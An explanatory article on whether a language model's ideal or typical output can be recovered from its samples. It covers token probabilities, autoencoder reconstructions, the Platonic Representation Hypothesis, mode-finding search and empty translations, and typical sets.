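# Can a language model's ideal or typical behaviour be recovered from its samples?

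## What would an ideal picture of a language model be?

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to every possible text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are built around language models. The program draws each reply at random, so sending the same request again will usually bring a different one. This raises the question of whether there is an ideal or typical version of what the model would write, and whether a person could work it out from the replies alone. Such a version could be called "platonic", after Plato's view that everyday objects are imperfect copies of ideal forms, but the word has no settled technical meaning in this use. A plainer name is "ideal picture", meaning a single object (a text, a set of numbers or a statement) meant to represent the model's behaviour or knowledge as a whole.

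### How a model produces a text

Language models work with tokens, which are short pieces of text. A common word is usually one token and a rare word several. Developers fix the vocabulary before training, typically at tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for each token in the vocabulary as the next one. The probability of a whole text $x$ with tokens $x_1, \dots, x_n$ then follows by multiplication:

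$$p(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

This is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. A special end marker also counts as a token, so that texts can finish. Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the", and the model gives "mat" a probability of 0.4 and a full stop after "mat" a probability of 0.5. The continuation "mat." then has probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The probability falls quickly as a text gets longer. If every token in a 200-token text had a probability of one quarter, the whole text would have a probability of about 1 in $10^{120}$, and nobody would ever see it sampled twice.

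To write something, the program draws one token at random according to the probabilities, appends it, computes the probabilities for the next position and draws again, until the end marker comes up. The result is a sample. Most systems also have a setting called temperature, $T$, which acts on the raw scores $z_i$ that the network computes for the tokens:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

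At temperature $T = 1$, the program samples from the model's own distribution. As $T$ approaches 0, it takes the top-scoring token every time, and above 1, unlikely tokens come up more often. A text drawn at temperature 0.5 is a sample from a different distribution, so anyone inferring a model from its samples needs to know the temperature.

The prompt is the text already in place when sampling begins. It matters more than the temperature, because every probability depends on the text that came before. A model has a separate distribution for each prompt, so "what the model would write" is defined only for a given prompt, which may be empty.

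The answer also depends on how far the model has been trained. A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large collection of web pages, books and code. Given a question, it may answer, or it may continue with more questions, as an exam paper would. Some researchers therefore describe a base model as a simulator of the many kinds of writer in its data. Developers turn it into a post-trained model by training it further, often on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, so that it follows instructions or acts as an assistant. Both kinds of model define a distribution over texts. The base model's distribution is an estimate of how text in its collection continues, but further training changes that distribution, and the result has no such simple interpretation.

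### Exact probabilities and no description

A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training has adjusted. Anyone who has them can run any text through the network and calculate the probability the model assigns to it. In that sense the weights are a complete description of the model, but nobody can say what such a model is like, even in a whole book.

Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023), in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science*, illustrate this with an imaginary "Newformer". A company publicly releases a model with an unfamiliar design, and it beats every existing model on nearly every test. Other laboratories confirm the scores but still cannot say what the Newformer does differently, because a test score measures how well a model performs, not what it did to get there. Holtzman and his colleagues think this problem persists even when a company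 releases a proprietary model, because researchers lack a vocabulary for what models do.

They also propose a measure of what a good description would be. A "behaviour" in their sense is a rule $B$ that takes a prompt and predicts some feature of the output of the model $M$, for instance whether it will get stuck repeating itself. A good rule makes this sum small:

$$|C(B)| + \alpha \, H(M \mid B)$$

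The first term is the length of the rule when written in a code $C$. The second is the uncertainty about the model's output that remains after the rule has made its prediction, weighted by $\alpha$. Without the first term, the best predictor of a model with its randomness switched off would be the model itself, which is perfectly accurate but explains nothing. The sum also depends on the choice of prompts, since a short rule might do well on the questions people really ask but fail on long strings of gibberish.

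So a language model is hard to summarise as well as hard to access, and there may be no short rule that describes it well. Jeff Clune, a researcher at the University of British Columbia, takes roughly that view in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026): "You can't reduce a trillion-parameter system to simple explanations."

Access to the model still makes a large difference. A person with only a chat window can collect replies and count them. If 30 out of 100 recommend seeing a doctor, the true rate is probably near 30%. Counting will not give the probability of any particular long reply, because that reply will not come up again.

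Some services also return token probabilities, though often only for the few most likely tokens at each position. A user can then tell from a single query whether a "yes" had a probability of 0.9 or 0.55. With samples alone, the user would need to ask many times.

An observer with the weights can compute the probability the model gives to any text, even one that would never appear in a sample, and can inspect the network's internal activity. But the probability that a reply recommends a doctor is the sum of the probabilities of all the replies that do, and there are far too many to add up. The observer would ordinarily estimate it by drawing samples and counting those that recommend a doctor, as someone without the weights would.

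### Four things the phrase could mean

Suppose a prompt asks for the result of one coin toss, and a model writes "heads" with probability 0.6 and "tails" with probability 0.4. Even here, "an ideal picture of the model" could mean several things.

An ideal picture could be one representative text, which here would be "heads". For longer outputs, such a text would give a reader a quick impression of the style and length to expect. But it is a weak prediction, since here it is wrong four times in ten and doesn't show that "tails" is nearly as common.

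An ideal picture of a language model could be the whole distribution of its replies to a prompt. For a coin toss, that might be the pair (0.6, 0.4). The distribution shows how often the model would do anything under that prompt, including the rare things, which matter most to someone who wants to know how many replies in a million would contain dangerous advice. For essays, the list of probabilities would be too long to store, and the model's weights are already about the most compact form of it that anyone has, so the problem of describing the distribution remains.

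A set of coordinates would be a less ambitious picture. The number 0.6 places this model on a line between one that writes "heads" half the time and one that writes it nine times in ten. Numbers from many prompts would place it on a larger map. Such a map is useful for comparing models, for example to notice that one closely resembles another or that an update has changed something. A reader would learn little from it about a single model considered alone.

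Finally, the phrase could mean an account of what the model knows. The model might answer that a fair coin lands heads half the time, even though the tosses it generates favour one side. Someone using a model to learn about the world wants this kind of picture, and the model's behaviour is only evidence of what it knows, and may be misleading.

An autoencoder, a network trained to compress an input and rebuild it, gives something more definite than any of these, but only for one input at a time.

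### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Machine-learning researchers already use the phrase "platonic representation" in a different sense. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. They were alluding to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only shadows on a wall. The shadows in their analogy are the training data, and the world is outside the cave. For the question about samples, the shadows are instead the texts that a single model writes, and that model is outside the cave.

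Huh and colleagues use "representation" to mean the list of numbers that a network computes internally for an input. Two networks' lists are not directly comparable, so they compared which inputs each network places near each other. They fed Wikipedia pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, then checked whether the pictures nearest to a picture matched the captions nearest to its caption. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours overlapped with those in the vision models. The overlap reached only 0.16 on a scale that runs to 1, and they left open whether this reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or poor agreement.

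Later work has narrowed the claim without settling it. Some of the measured similarity between networks may be due to chance. On several measures, wider networks score as more alike even when they have nothing in common, and deeper networks have more pairs of layers from which to report the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, estimated the chance score by shuffling which caption went with which picture, and corrected for it. Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure, compares all the similarities between items at once. After the correction, its correlation with language-model ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which items are near which, and offered this as a refinement of the hypothesis.

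Models may agree only roughly even about which items are neighbours. The original comparison used 1,024 picture–caption pairs, so an item's nearest neighbour was often not very close to it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the overlap between vision and language models' ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap held steady when they counted the nearest 1% of the collection as neighbours instead. This suggests that vision and language models agree about broad categories but arrange the details differently. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply that ten neighbours cover shorter distances in a larger collection, so at least part of the fall reflects a stricter test. That is fair, but pairs of models of the same kind (two language models, or two vision models) kept overlaps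 of 0.35 to 0.62 after the same enlargement, so the stricter test is unlikely to explain the whole fall.

Researchers still dispute whether models also share a large-scale layout. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) linked all the items in each model into a minimum spanning tree, the shortest network of links that connects everything. More capable models shared more of these links, though the distances matched much less closely. Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the tree mostly repeats the local result. They also showed that the correction for chance can itself erase a trend when applied to the best match over many layers, and they consider global convergence an open question.

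Recent evidence on whether language models converge on a shared representation is mixed. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that untrained language models are more alike than trained ones (0.864 against 0.612 on CKA, a similarity measure), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from shared network design. Chance can inflate raw CKA scores, however, so the gap needs careful interpretation. By contrast, Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, found similarities in how models' internal activity affects their output. For each word, they computed the direction in a model's internal numbers that most encourages the model to produce that word. A single rotation, fitted on some of the words, approximately mapped the directions for other words from one model to another. They took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in a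 model trained only on text, rotated it into a model that also handles images, and added it while that model processed a photograph of a dog. The model's answer changed from "dog" to "elephant". This result is harder to attribute to chance than a similarity score, but an approximate rotation does not establish that the models share a single representation.

Even if the hypothesis were right in its strongest form, it would not show how to read any one model from its samples. All these comparisons use the numbers inside the networks, which a person with only samples cannot see. They produce a score for how well two models match or a map from one to the other, and neither describes what a model would write. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, add that "convergence does not imply human interpretability", because two models could arrive at the same internal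 distinction and people might have no concept for it.

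## What does an autoencoder's reconstruction show that a language model's sample does not?

An autoencoder is a neural network with two halves. The encoder turns an input, such as a photograph, into a code, which is a list of numbers much shorter than the input. The decoder turns the code back into something the size of the original, called the reconstruction. Training adjusts both halves to make the reconstructions match the inputs as closely as possible. The code is too short to hold everything, so some detail is lost, and a person can look at the reconstruction to see what was lost.

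For images, a common measure of the mismatch is squared error. The error for one pixel is $(x - g(z))^2$, where $x$ is the pixel's true brightness, $z$ is the code and $g(z)$ is the decoder's output for that pixel. These errors are summed over the pixels and averaged over the training images. This measure determines what a reconstruction looks like where the code has lost information about the image.

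### Why lost detail turns into blur

Many images may share a code, or have codes too close together for the decoder to separate. The decoder has to produce the same output for all of them, and the best output is the one with the lowest average error. Write $m = E[x \mid z]$ for the average brightness of the pixel among the images with code $z$. Replacing $x - g(z)$ with $(x - m) + (m - g(z))$ and expanding the square gives:

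$$E[(x - g(z))^2 \mid z] = (g(z) - m)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(x \mid z)$$

The cross term disappears because $x - m$ averages to zero. The decoder affects only the first term on the right, which is zero when $g(z) = m$. So the best reconstruction is the conditional mean, the average of all the inputs the code could stand for. The second term is the spread of those inputs around their average. *Mixture Density Networks* (Bishop, 1994) derives the same result for any network trained on squared error, assuming unlimited data and a sufficiently flexible network.

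If half the images with a certain code are white (1) at a given pixel and half are black (0), a decoder that outputs grey (0.5) there has a squared error of 0.25 every time. A decoder that outputs white has a squared error of 0 half the time and 1 the other half, which averages 0.5. Grey gives the lower average squared error, although none of the images is grey at that pixel.

Across a whole picture, this produces blur. If a reconstructed face has a sharp outline and smeared hair, the viewer can tell from that one picture, without seeing the original, that the code kept the outline and lost the individual hairs. The same code always gives the same picture, so the result doesn't depend on chance.

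Blur has its own ambiguities. The decoder would also output grey if every image had a grey pixel there, so the viewer has to know what hair looks like to tell that the grey is an average. Averages also don't show how pixels vary together. The decoder outputs two greys whether two neighbouring pixels are always the same colour or always opposite colours. And a badly trained decoder may blur a detail that the code contains.

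Bishop points out that an average of correct answers can be wrong. A robot arm can often reach the same point with its elbow up or down, but a network that averages the two sets of joint angles will put the hand somewhere else. Bishop's solution was a network that outputs a probability distribution instead of one average. A language model similarly outputs a probability distribution at every token.

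### Where a language model keeps its blur

A language model's probabilities are themselves a conditional mean. A one-hot vector represents a token as a list of zeros with a single 1 in that token's place. For a coin toss, "heads" is (1, 0) and "tails" is (0, 1). If 60% of the texts that begin a certain way continue with "heads" and the rest with "tails", the average of the vectors is (0.6, 0.4), which is also the ideal set of next-token probabilities. Bishop shows that training on cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, leads to the same average as training on squared error.

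The pair (0.6, 0.4) therefore corresponds to a grey pixel in an autoencoder's reconstruction. A screen can display grey, but no word means "60% heads". Sampling picks one token at each position, so a sample shows a definite choice even where the probabilities were evenly spread.

Suppose a model writes "The meeting is on Tuesday." It may have given "Tuesday" a probability of 0.99, or given each day of the week a probability of one in seven, and the sentence alone doesn't show which. Repeated sampling would distinguish the two cases, because if every day were equally likely, five samples would all name the same day only about once in 2,400 tries. This works for a small feature such as a weekday, but averaging whole texts is harder.

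A standard language model also has no short code for a text. Instead, it has one list of internal numbers for each token position, as *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, uses 768 numbers per position, so a 1,000-token text produces 768,000 numbers at the last layer alone.

These numbers appear to preserve all the information in the text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that different texts produce different internal numbers in a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. They ran billions of comparisons on six models and found no two texts that produced the same numbers. They also wrote an algorithm that recovers the exact text from the numbers.

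That reconstruction is perfect, but it shows little about what the model has learned, because the proof also covers an untrained network with random weights. An autoencoder's picture is informative because the code is too small to hold the whole input, so the network has to discard some of it, whereas a language model's internal numbers have no such limit.

### Loss on a given text

The nearest thing to reconstruction error in an ordinary language model is its loss on a text that somebody supplies. For each token, this is:

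$$\ell_t = -\log_2 p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

If a language model gives "Tuesday" a probability of 0.99, the loss on that word is about 0.01 bits. If the probability is one in seven, the loss is 2.8 bits. Anyone with access to the probabilities could shade each word by its loss to show where the model's predictions were uncertain, much as blur shows where a picture is unreliable. *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?* (2026) uses token-level scores similarly. It compares pairs of slightly different prompts and checks whether the change in loss falls on the words that matter to the difference. If it falls mostly on other words, the model may have reached a correct answer for the wrong reason.

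Loss is still a poor substitute for a reconstruction. It doesn't distinguish a model's errors from randomness in the text, since even a model that gives every face of a fair die the correct probability has a loss of about 2.6 bits on each roll. It is also measured on a text the observer chose, so it won't reveal something the observer never thought to test.

An average over a long text can hide an error. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the task of copying a string of zeros and ones. If a transformer of a common type can confidently copy some string at any length, then there are other long strings that it copies wrongly with almost the same average loss, because changing one bit in a very long input hardly changes the model's probabilities.

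For example, a model that copies a thousand zeros may also write a thousand zeros when the last digit should be a one. If it gives the correct last digit a probability of one in a thousand, its log loss on that digit is about 10 bits, but its average loss over the string rises by only about 0.01 bits per digit. Veličković and colleagues saw this pattern in a small model trained to copy and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3 4B.

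Average loss also mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose two models each answer yes-or-no questions with a fixed confidence. By Veličković and colleagues' formula, a model that is right 70% of the time with 70% confidence has a loss of 0.61, in natural-log units. A model that is right 80% of the time with 99% confidence is more accurate but has a higher loss, 0.93, because each wrong answer given with 99% confidence adds a lot to the average.

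The calculation also supplies the correct preceding text at every position, whereas a model generating text has to continue from its own mistakes. Pathak, Jain and Berg (2026) encountered this problem in *Repurposing Pre-trained LLMs as High Fidelity Continuous Text Autoencoders*, where they trained language models to rebuild documents from a code. Giving one model more trainable weights cut its loss from 0.083 to 0.012, but the share of documents it rebuilt word for word fell from 30.6% to 0.4%. For a second model, loss and reconstruction improved together. They eventually chose their systems based on what the systems generated.

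### Giving a language model a code

Researchers have long tried to build the missing bottleneck into a language model. In *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015) found that a plain text autoencoder's codes were badly organised. When they decoded points on the line between two sentences' codes, they got nonsense such as "horses are to buy any groceries". They turned to a variational autoencoder, in which the encoder maps each text to a distribution over nearby codes instead of a single code.

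Training a variational autoencoder maximises a lower bound on the log-probability of the text:

$$\log p(x) \ge E_{q(z \mid x)}[\log p(x \mid z)] - \mathrm{KL}(q(z \mid x) \,\|\, p(z))$$

Here $q(z \mid x)$ is the cloud for text $x$, and $p(z)$ is a standard bell-shaped distribution, the same for every text. The first term rewards the decoder for rebuilding the text from a code drawn from the cloud. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. It penalises the information that the code carries about the text, because a cloud must differ from the standard distribution to carry any. The penalty also pushes the clouds to fill the space without gaps, so a point between two codes is more likely to decode into a sentence.

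In most of Bowman and colleagues' first training runs, the KL term fell to zero. Every text had the same cloud, so the code carried no information and the decoder ignored it. A "reconstruction" from such a model is just an ordinary sample. This failure is called posterior collapse, after the statistical name for $q(z \mid x)$. It happens because the decoder is itself a language model and can predict most words from the words before them, which early in training is easier than learning to use a noisy code. Once the decoder ignores the code, the encoder gets almost no signal for improving it.

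They tried two remedies. They set the weight on the KL term to zero at first and raised it gradually, so that the model could begin by using the code without penalty. They also hid some of the preceding words from the decoder during training, to make the code more useful. Together these prevented a complete collapse, but the code still carried little information. On a standard collection of sentences, the KL term made up only 2 units of a total loss of 101, and 2 units is roughly enough information to choose between seven equally likely options. When they hid all the preceding words, the KL term rose to 15 but the total loss worsened to 125.

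A version trained on novels reconstructed "How are you doing?" as "what are you doing?", and "we looked out at the setting sun" as "they were laughing at the same time". Bowman and colleagues concluded from such reconstructions that the codes mostly kept the number of words, their parts of speech and some information about the topic.

### Fluent mistakes instead of blur

A person can only tell that a text autoencoder has lost a detail by comparing its output with the original. Nothing in "they were laughing at the same time" shows that the original mentioned the sun. The decoder's uncertainty remains in its token probabilities, but choosing one token at a time removes it from the text, just as in an ordinary language model. So even with a code, a text autoencoder's output lacks the visible blur that makes an image reconstruction useful.

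Better systems make the same kind of mistake less often. *SONAR*, which Meta released in 2023, turns a passage of up to 512 tokens into 1,024 numbers and back. *Literature Review of Text AutoEncoders* tests it on a few paragraphs and recovers almost the original wording. But where one paragraph says that a user can encode French and decode English, the reconstruction swaps the two languages. A weaker system, built on Google's T5 model, turned the names of three autoencoders into "SONAR2, TomatoBox, and Text4Loaded". A reader who might suspect "TomatoBox" would have no reason to suspect the swapped languages.

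BigVAE, from 2023, attached a variational autoencoder to Mistral 7B, a language model with seven billion weights. It added two adapters, small sets of trainable weights that change what a model does while the original weights stay fixed. With one adapter the model is an encoder that turns 64 tokens into a vector of 768 numbers, and with the other it is a decoder.

The decoder first learned to rebuild the 64 tokens from the vector. The author then froze the encoder, restarted the decoder's adapter and trained it to produce those 64 tokens followed by the next 64, with the earlier text available. The finished system can therefore continue a story guided by a vector. In the first version, averaging vectors or moving between them didn't work, and the author fixed this by raising the weight on the KL term from 0.01 to 0.1. Changing how the decoder attends to the vector seemed to prevent most or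 all of the posterior collapse.

The author's larger claim was that the codes give access to the logic behind a text as well as its wording, and that Mistral must already have had this ability because so little extra training brought it out. The evidence was a set of examples, one of which combined a story opening about a girl and her dog with the code for a passage about a sudden downpour. One of the four continuations had a rainstorm, another had the girl getting wet at a spring, and the other two had no rain. A user who wanted to reconstruct texts reported that the codes neither rebuilt nor steered them well, but said a mistake in running the program might have been the cause. The four continuations and this single report are both weak evidence.

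A more recent system, Pathak and colleagues' LLMAE, appends 256 trainable tokens to a document of up to 1,024 tokens and runs both through a small language model. About two-thirds of the way through the network, it blocks all access to the document, so the remaining layers rebuild the text from the appended tokens' 256 vectors. The version built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-0.5B reproduced 97.4% of unseen news articles word for word.

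That is a remarkable score, but the code is hardly a summary. It contains 256 × 896 numbers, or about 229,000, for at most 1,024 tokens. At 16 bits each, they take up around 200 times as much space as the tokens. Pathak and colleagues needed a fixed-length code to generate text in other ways, but this one is too large to force the model to keep only the important information.

Reconstructions from a code of only 64 vectors were poor. The version built on a small Gemma model kept the topic and structure of a news article but replaced words and mangled names, and the Qwen version drifted into unrelated text. Neither result looks like blur, and averaging two codes doesn't produce blur either. The decoder wrote about a "tired golden cat" when given the average of the codes for a sentence about a tabby cat and one about a golden retriever. When given the average for arguments for and against cycle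 lanes, it wrote that safer roads "slow emergency injuries".

Pathak and colleagues also tested how much of the randomness in a model's text comes from decoding when the model has a good code, and how much comes from the code itself. They trained a separate network to generate codes for captions of photographs, and then decoded them. Decoding the same code five times with random sampling changed only 1.6% of the words on average, while decoding five different codes for the same photograph changed 83%. The code almost entirely determines the text, but the code itself is drawn at random, so a reader of one caption still can't tell which details the network was sure of.

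### Whose knowledge does a reconstruction show?

Even if someone built a text autoencoder that clearly showed what it had kept, it would still be uncertain whether that reflected the original language model or the parts added to it.

LLMAE's results depend on the added parts. With the bottleneck at layer 11 of the Gemma model, the system rebuilt 53.6% of documents word for word, before later improvements, but with it at layer 2 or 14 the system rebuilt none. For Qwen, training on short documents first instead of in random order cut the share rebuilt word for word from 36.6% to 1.2%. Each original model stayed the same across these comparisons, so the failures cannot show that the models lacked some knowledge.

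Lack of room does not explain the failure with 64 vectors either. A code of that size could hold most of the text, but direct training had failed to find one. Pathak and colleagues froze the working 256-vector system and trained a separate network to compress its codes to 64 vectors and expand them again. The result rebuilt 34.2% of documents exactly, while the Qwen system trained with 64 vectors from the start rebuilt none.

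Successful reconstruction is no easier to interpret. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) used no encoder and left the language model unchanged. For each text, they adjusted a single input vector until the model would produce that text after it. With Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for passages of up to 1,568 tokens, at 99% accuracy when the model was given the correct preceding tokens for each prediction.

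They then separated what the vector contributed from what the model could predict without it. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B reconstructed up to 1,024 tokens of text from published books, and it predicted about 720 more tokens correctly with the vector than without it. For strings of random words, the limit was 460 tokens, and nearly all the correct predictions depended on the vector. The vector reduced total loss by about the same amount in both cases (3,292 for books and 3,383 for random words). The figure was similar for fan fiction published after the model's release, so the model had probably not just memorised the books.

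Accurate reconstruction alone does not show that a model has learned anything about a text, because a model can also reproduce 460 random words from a vector. The model's own contribution is the difference between its reconstruction of books and of random text, which comes from how well it predicts each passage. The model's loss on the passage measures this, and an observer can compute that loss without a vector.

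Some researchers take the safer approach of treating reconstruction as a test of the code. *Context Cascade Compression* (2025) gives the decoder a compressed text with the instruction "repeat the text:" and uses the decoder's accuracy to measure how much information survived the compression. The paper makes no claim from this about what the language model knew beforehand.

What the original model learned affects the reconstruction more when the code is incomplete and the decoder has to fill the gaps. *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression* (2026) describes a system that deletes parts of texts by rule and prompts Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, with no extra training, to restore them. The system has no trained encoder, so anything the output adds to the surviving text comes from Gemini. Models given this task sometimes cut difficult passages short or invent content, so the system tries again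 if the output is more than 15% longer or shorter than the original's estimated length. This check misses an invented name of the right length, and a reader who sees only the output can't distinguish it from a name that Gemini restored correctly.

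## Can one text stand for everything a model would write?

A text that stood for a language model would have to represent every reply the model might give to a prompt, whereas an autoencoder's reconstruction represents a single input. The natural candidates are the most probable reply, a reply drawn at random, and the reply most similar to all the others.

### The most probable text

The mode of a distribution is its single most probable output. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the mode of one toss is "heads", which is a reasonable guess. The mode is much less useful for long outputs. If someone tosses the coin 100 times, the most probable sequence is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result of every toss. Its probability is:

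$$0.6^{100} \approx 6.5 \times 10^{-23}$$

Someone who had generated a new sequence of 100 tosses every second since the Big Bang would have about a 1 in 35,000 chance of ever having got it.

Any particular sequence with 60 heads and 40 tails is even less likely:

$$0.6^{60} \times 0.4^{40} \approx 5.9 \times 10^{-30}$$

But there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, so together they have about 8% of the probability. The sequences with 50 to 70 heads together have about 97%. So nearly every sampled sequence has roughly 60 heads, although each one is far less probable than the sequence of 100 heads.

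Information theorists call this large group the typical set. Its definition uses the entropy $H$, the average of $-\log_2 p$ for one toss, which is 0.971 bits for this coin. Given a small tolerance $\varepsilon$, a sequence of $n$ tosses belongs to the typical set if:

$$\left| -\frac{1}{n} \log_2 p(x_1, \dots, x_n) - H \right| \le \varepsilon$$

For 100 tosses and a tolerance of 0.06, these are exactly the sequences with 50 to 70 heads. The sequence of 100 heads has only 0.737 bits per toss, so it is well outside the set.

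The probability of landing in the typical set approaches 1 as $n$ grows, however small the tolerance. This is the asymptotic equipartition property. For independent tosses, it follows from the law of large numbers, because the log-probability of a sequence is a sum of independent terms. The set has at most $2^{n(H+\varepsilon)}$ members, each with a probability of roughly $2^{-nH}$. With 1,000 tosses and the same tolerance of 0.06, the probability that a sequence falls outside the set is less than one in a billion.

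Tokens in a text depend on one another, but the property also holds for many sources with such dependence, provided that their statistics don't change over time and that one long output is enough to estimate them. A reply to a prompt has a beginning and an end, so for language models the typical set is only an approximation. Still, a long reply is usually one of a vast number of possible replies, each unlikely on its own.

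### Empty translations

Replies also vary in length, and short texts tend to be individually more probable. Suppose the person has a 1% chance of stopping before each toss. The average sequence then has 99 tosses, but the most probable one has none, with a probability of 1%. The next most probable is a single head, at about 0.6%, and every extra toss lowers the probability.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the same thing in an English-to-German translation system. Translation systems normally use beam search, which extends several partial translations at once and keeps only the most probable few at each step, so it can miss the mode. Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a search that is guaranteed to find it. Adding a token always lowers a text's probability, so their program could discard any partial translation that was already less probable than the best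 complete one found so far.

The most probable translation was empty for 51.8% of the 2,169 test sentences. Exact search, which always finds that translation, scored 2.1 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation. Beam search scored 30.3, and it did better because it missed the most probable translation for more than half the sentences. In a larger system, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences. Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the models, which they thought needed "just the right amount of beam search errors" to work.

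Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, thought the problem was using the mode, the single most probable translation, at all. They trained systems to translate between English and German, Nepali or Sinhala, and sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence. On text like the training data, these samples covered only 16% to 58% of the model's probability on average, depending on the language pair. For Nepali and Sinhala text from other sources, they covered less than 1%. Eikema and Aziz argued that the mode is close to arbitrary when the probability is spread so thinly.

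Empty translations were also rare among the samples. On text like the training data, between 7% and 29% of sentences had at least one empty translation among their 1,000 samples, and those sentences had an average of 1.2 empty translations. The samples also matched human translations in length and word choice better than beam search output did. The samples were about the right length, but an evaluator who looked only at the modes would conclude that these systems wrote far too little.

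The mode can also change with details of training that have little to do with what a model has learned. *Digging Errors in NMT* (2021) reports that the share of empty modes fell sharply, in one case almost to zero, when developers added machine-made translations to the training data or turned off label smoothing. During training, label smoothing moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others, including the end marker. The paper takes these results as evidence that the mode is a poor test of a model.

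In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2020), Ari Holtzman and colleagues showed that using beam search to find probable text made GPT-2 repeat itself in open-ended writing. The tokens that beam search chose were, on average, much more probable than the tokens in text written by people. Human writing regularly includes words to which a model assigns low probability, so a text made only of likely words is unusual.

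### Modes of a perfect model

A bad mode does not have to come from a badly trained model. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a task with $N$ equally good outputs. In a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of the training examples, something has replaced the good output with one of ten bad ones. A model that learned this data perfectly would give each good output a probability of $(1-\varepsilon)/N$ and each bad one $\varepsilon/10$. The bad outputs become the most probable when:

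$$\varepsilon > \frac{10}{N + 10}$$

A short sentence might have 20 good translations, so the mode is bad only if bad outputs make up more than a third of the data. A scientific paper might have $2^{100}$ good abstracts, which lowers the threshold to about $8 \times 10^{-30}$. If even one example in a trillion were bad, a perfect model's mode would be bad, although its users would almost never see a bad abstract.

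The mode can also be better than the samples. Yoshida and colleagues describe a model of good 100-word stories in which each word has a one in ten chance of a spelling error. A typical sample has ten errors, and only about one in 38,000 has none. (The paper gives this chance as $10^{-100}$, which is the chance that every word is wrong.) The mode has no errors, because each word is more likely to be right than wrong. In this respect the mode comes close to one of Plato's ideal forms. But all the stories in the example are equally probable, so even this mode wouldn't show a reader what the stories are usually about.

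Yoshida and colleagues used exact search to find LLaMA-7B's most probable reply, or mode, for each of 1,000 instructions written for chat assistants. LLaMA-7B is a base model from Meta, and its mode was empty for 70.7% of the instructions. The mode was empty less often for Alpaca (16%) and Guanaco (7.7%), two versions of the model trained further to follow instructions. The instructions for which LLaMA's mode was not empty mostly asked for a fact with a single answer. The mode therefore worked best when there were few good replies to choose from, and a reader needs a summary least in those cases.

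### Choosing the length first

Perhaps the mode only needs a little help. Yoshida and colleagues searched for the most probable text of a fixed length, and found that the results were nearly always fluent and relevant as long as the length was sufficient. They translated a Chinese headline about a bombing in Thailand with a small translation model:

| Length in tokens | Most probable translation | Probability |
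|---|---|---|
| Any | (empty) | 1 in 2,700 |
| 4 | Four people died | 1 in 10,000 |
| 8 | In Thailand, four people died. | 1 in 32,000 |
| 12 | The bombing of the Thai tourist zone killed four people. | 1 in 15,000 |

The last translation is good, but it ranked below an empty one that was only about five times as probable. Exact search at a fixed length is slow, so Yoshida and colleagues stopped at 12 tokens. Stahlberg and Byrne found something similar on the sentences their search could handle. When they fixed the length to that of the human translation, the most probable text scored 37.9 BLEU, slightly above beam search at 37.0. Setting only a minimum length did not help much, because the search still found translations that were too short.

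So probable texts can be good, but someone has to choose the length, and each length has a different mode. LLaMA's mode also had problems besides length, such as sometimes repeating the prompt. To address this, Yoshida and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise good replies and used it to guide an approximate search. Human raters preferred the guided replies 55% of the time and those from ordinary beam search 30.5% of the time. But the classifier was trained using a separate model that scores the quality of replies, so the results partly reflected that model's scoring as well as LLaMA's own distribution.

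### Sharpened distributions

Another approach is to move only part of the way towards the mode. If $p(x)$ is the probability of a whole text, the power distribution is:

$$\pi_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}$$

At $\alpha = 1$ this is the model's own distribution. As $\alpha$ grows, probability shifts from the less probable texts to the more probable ones, until only the mode is left. For the coin, $\alpha = 4$ raises the chance of heads on each toss from 60% to about 84%. A typical sequence then has about 84 heads in 100 tosses, so an observer would overestimate the original coin's bias towards heads.

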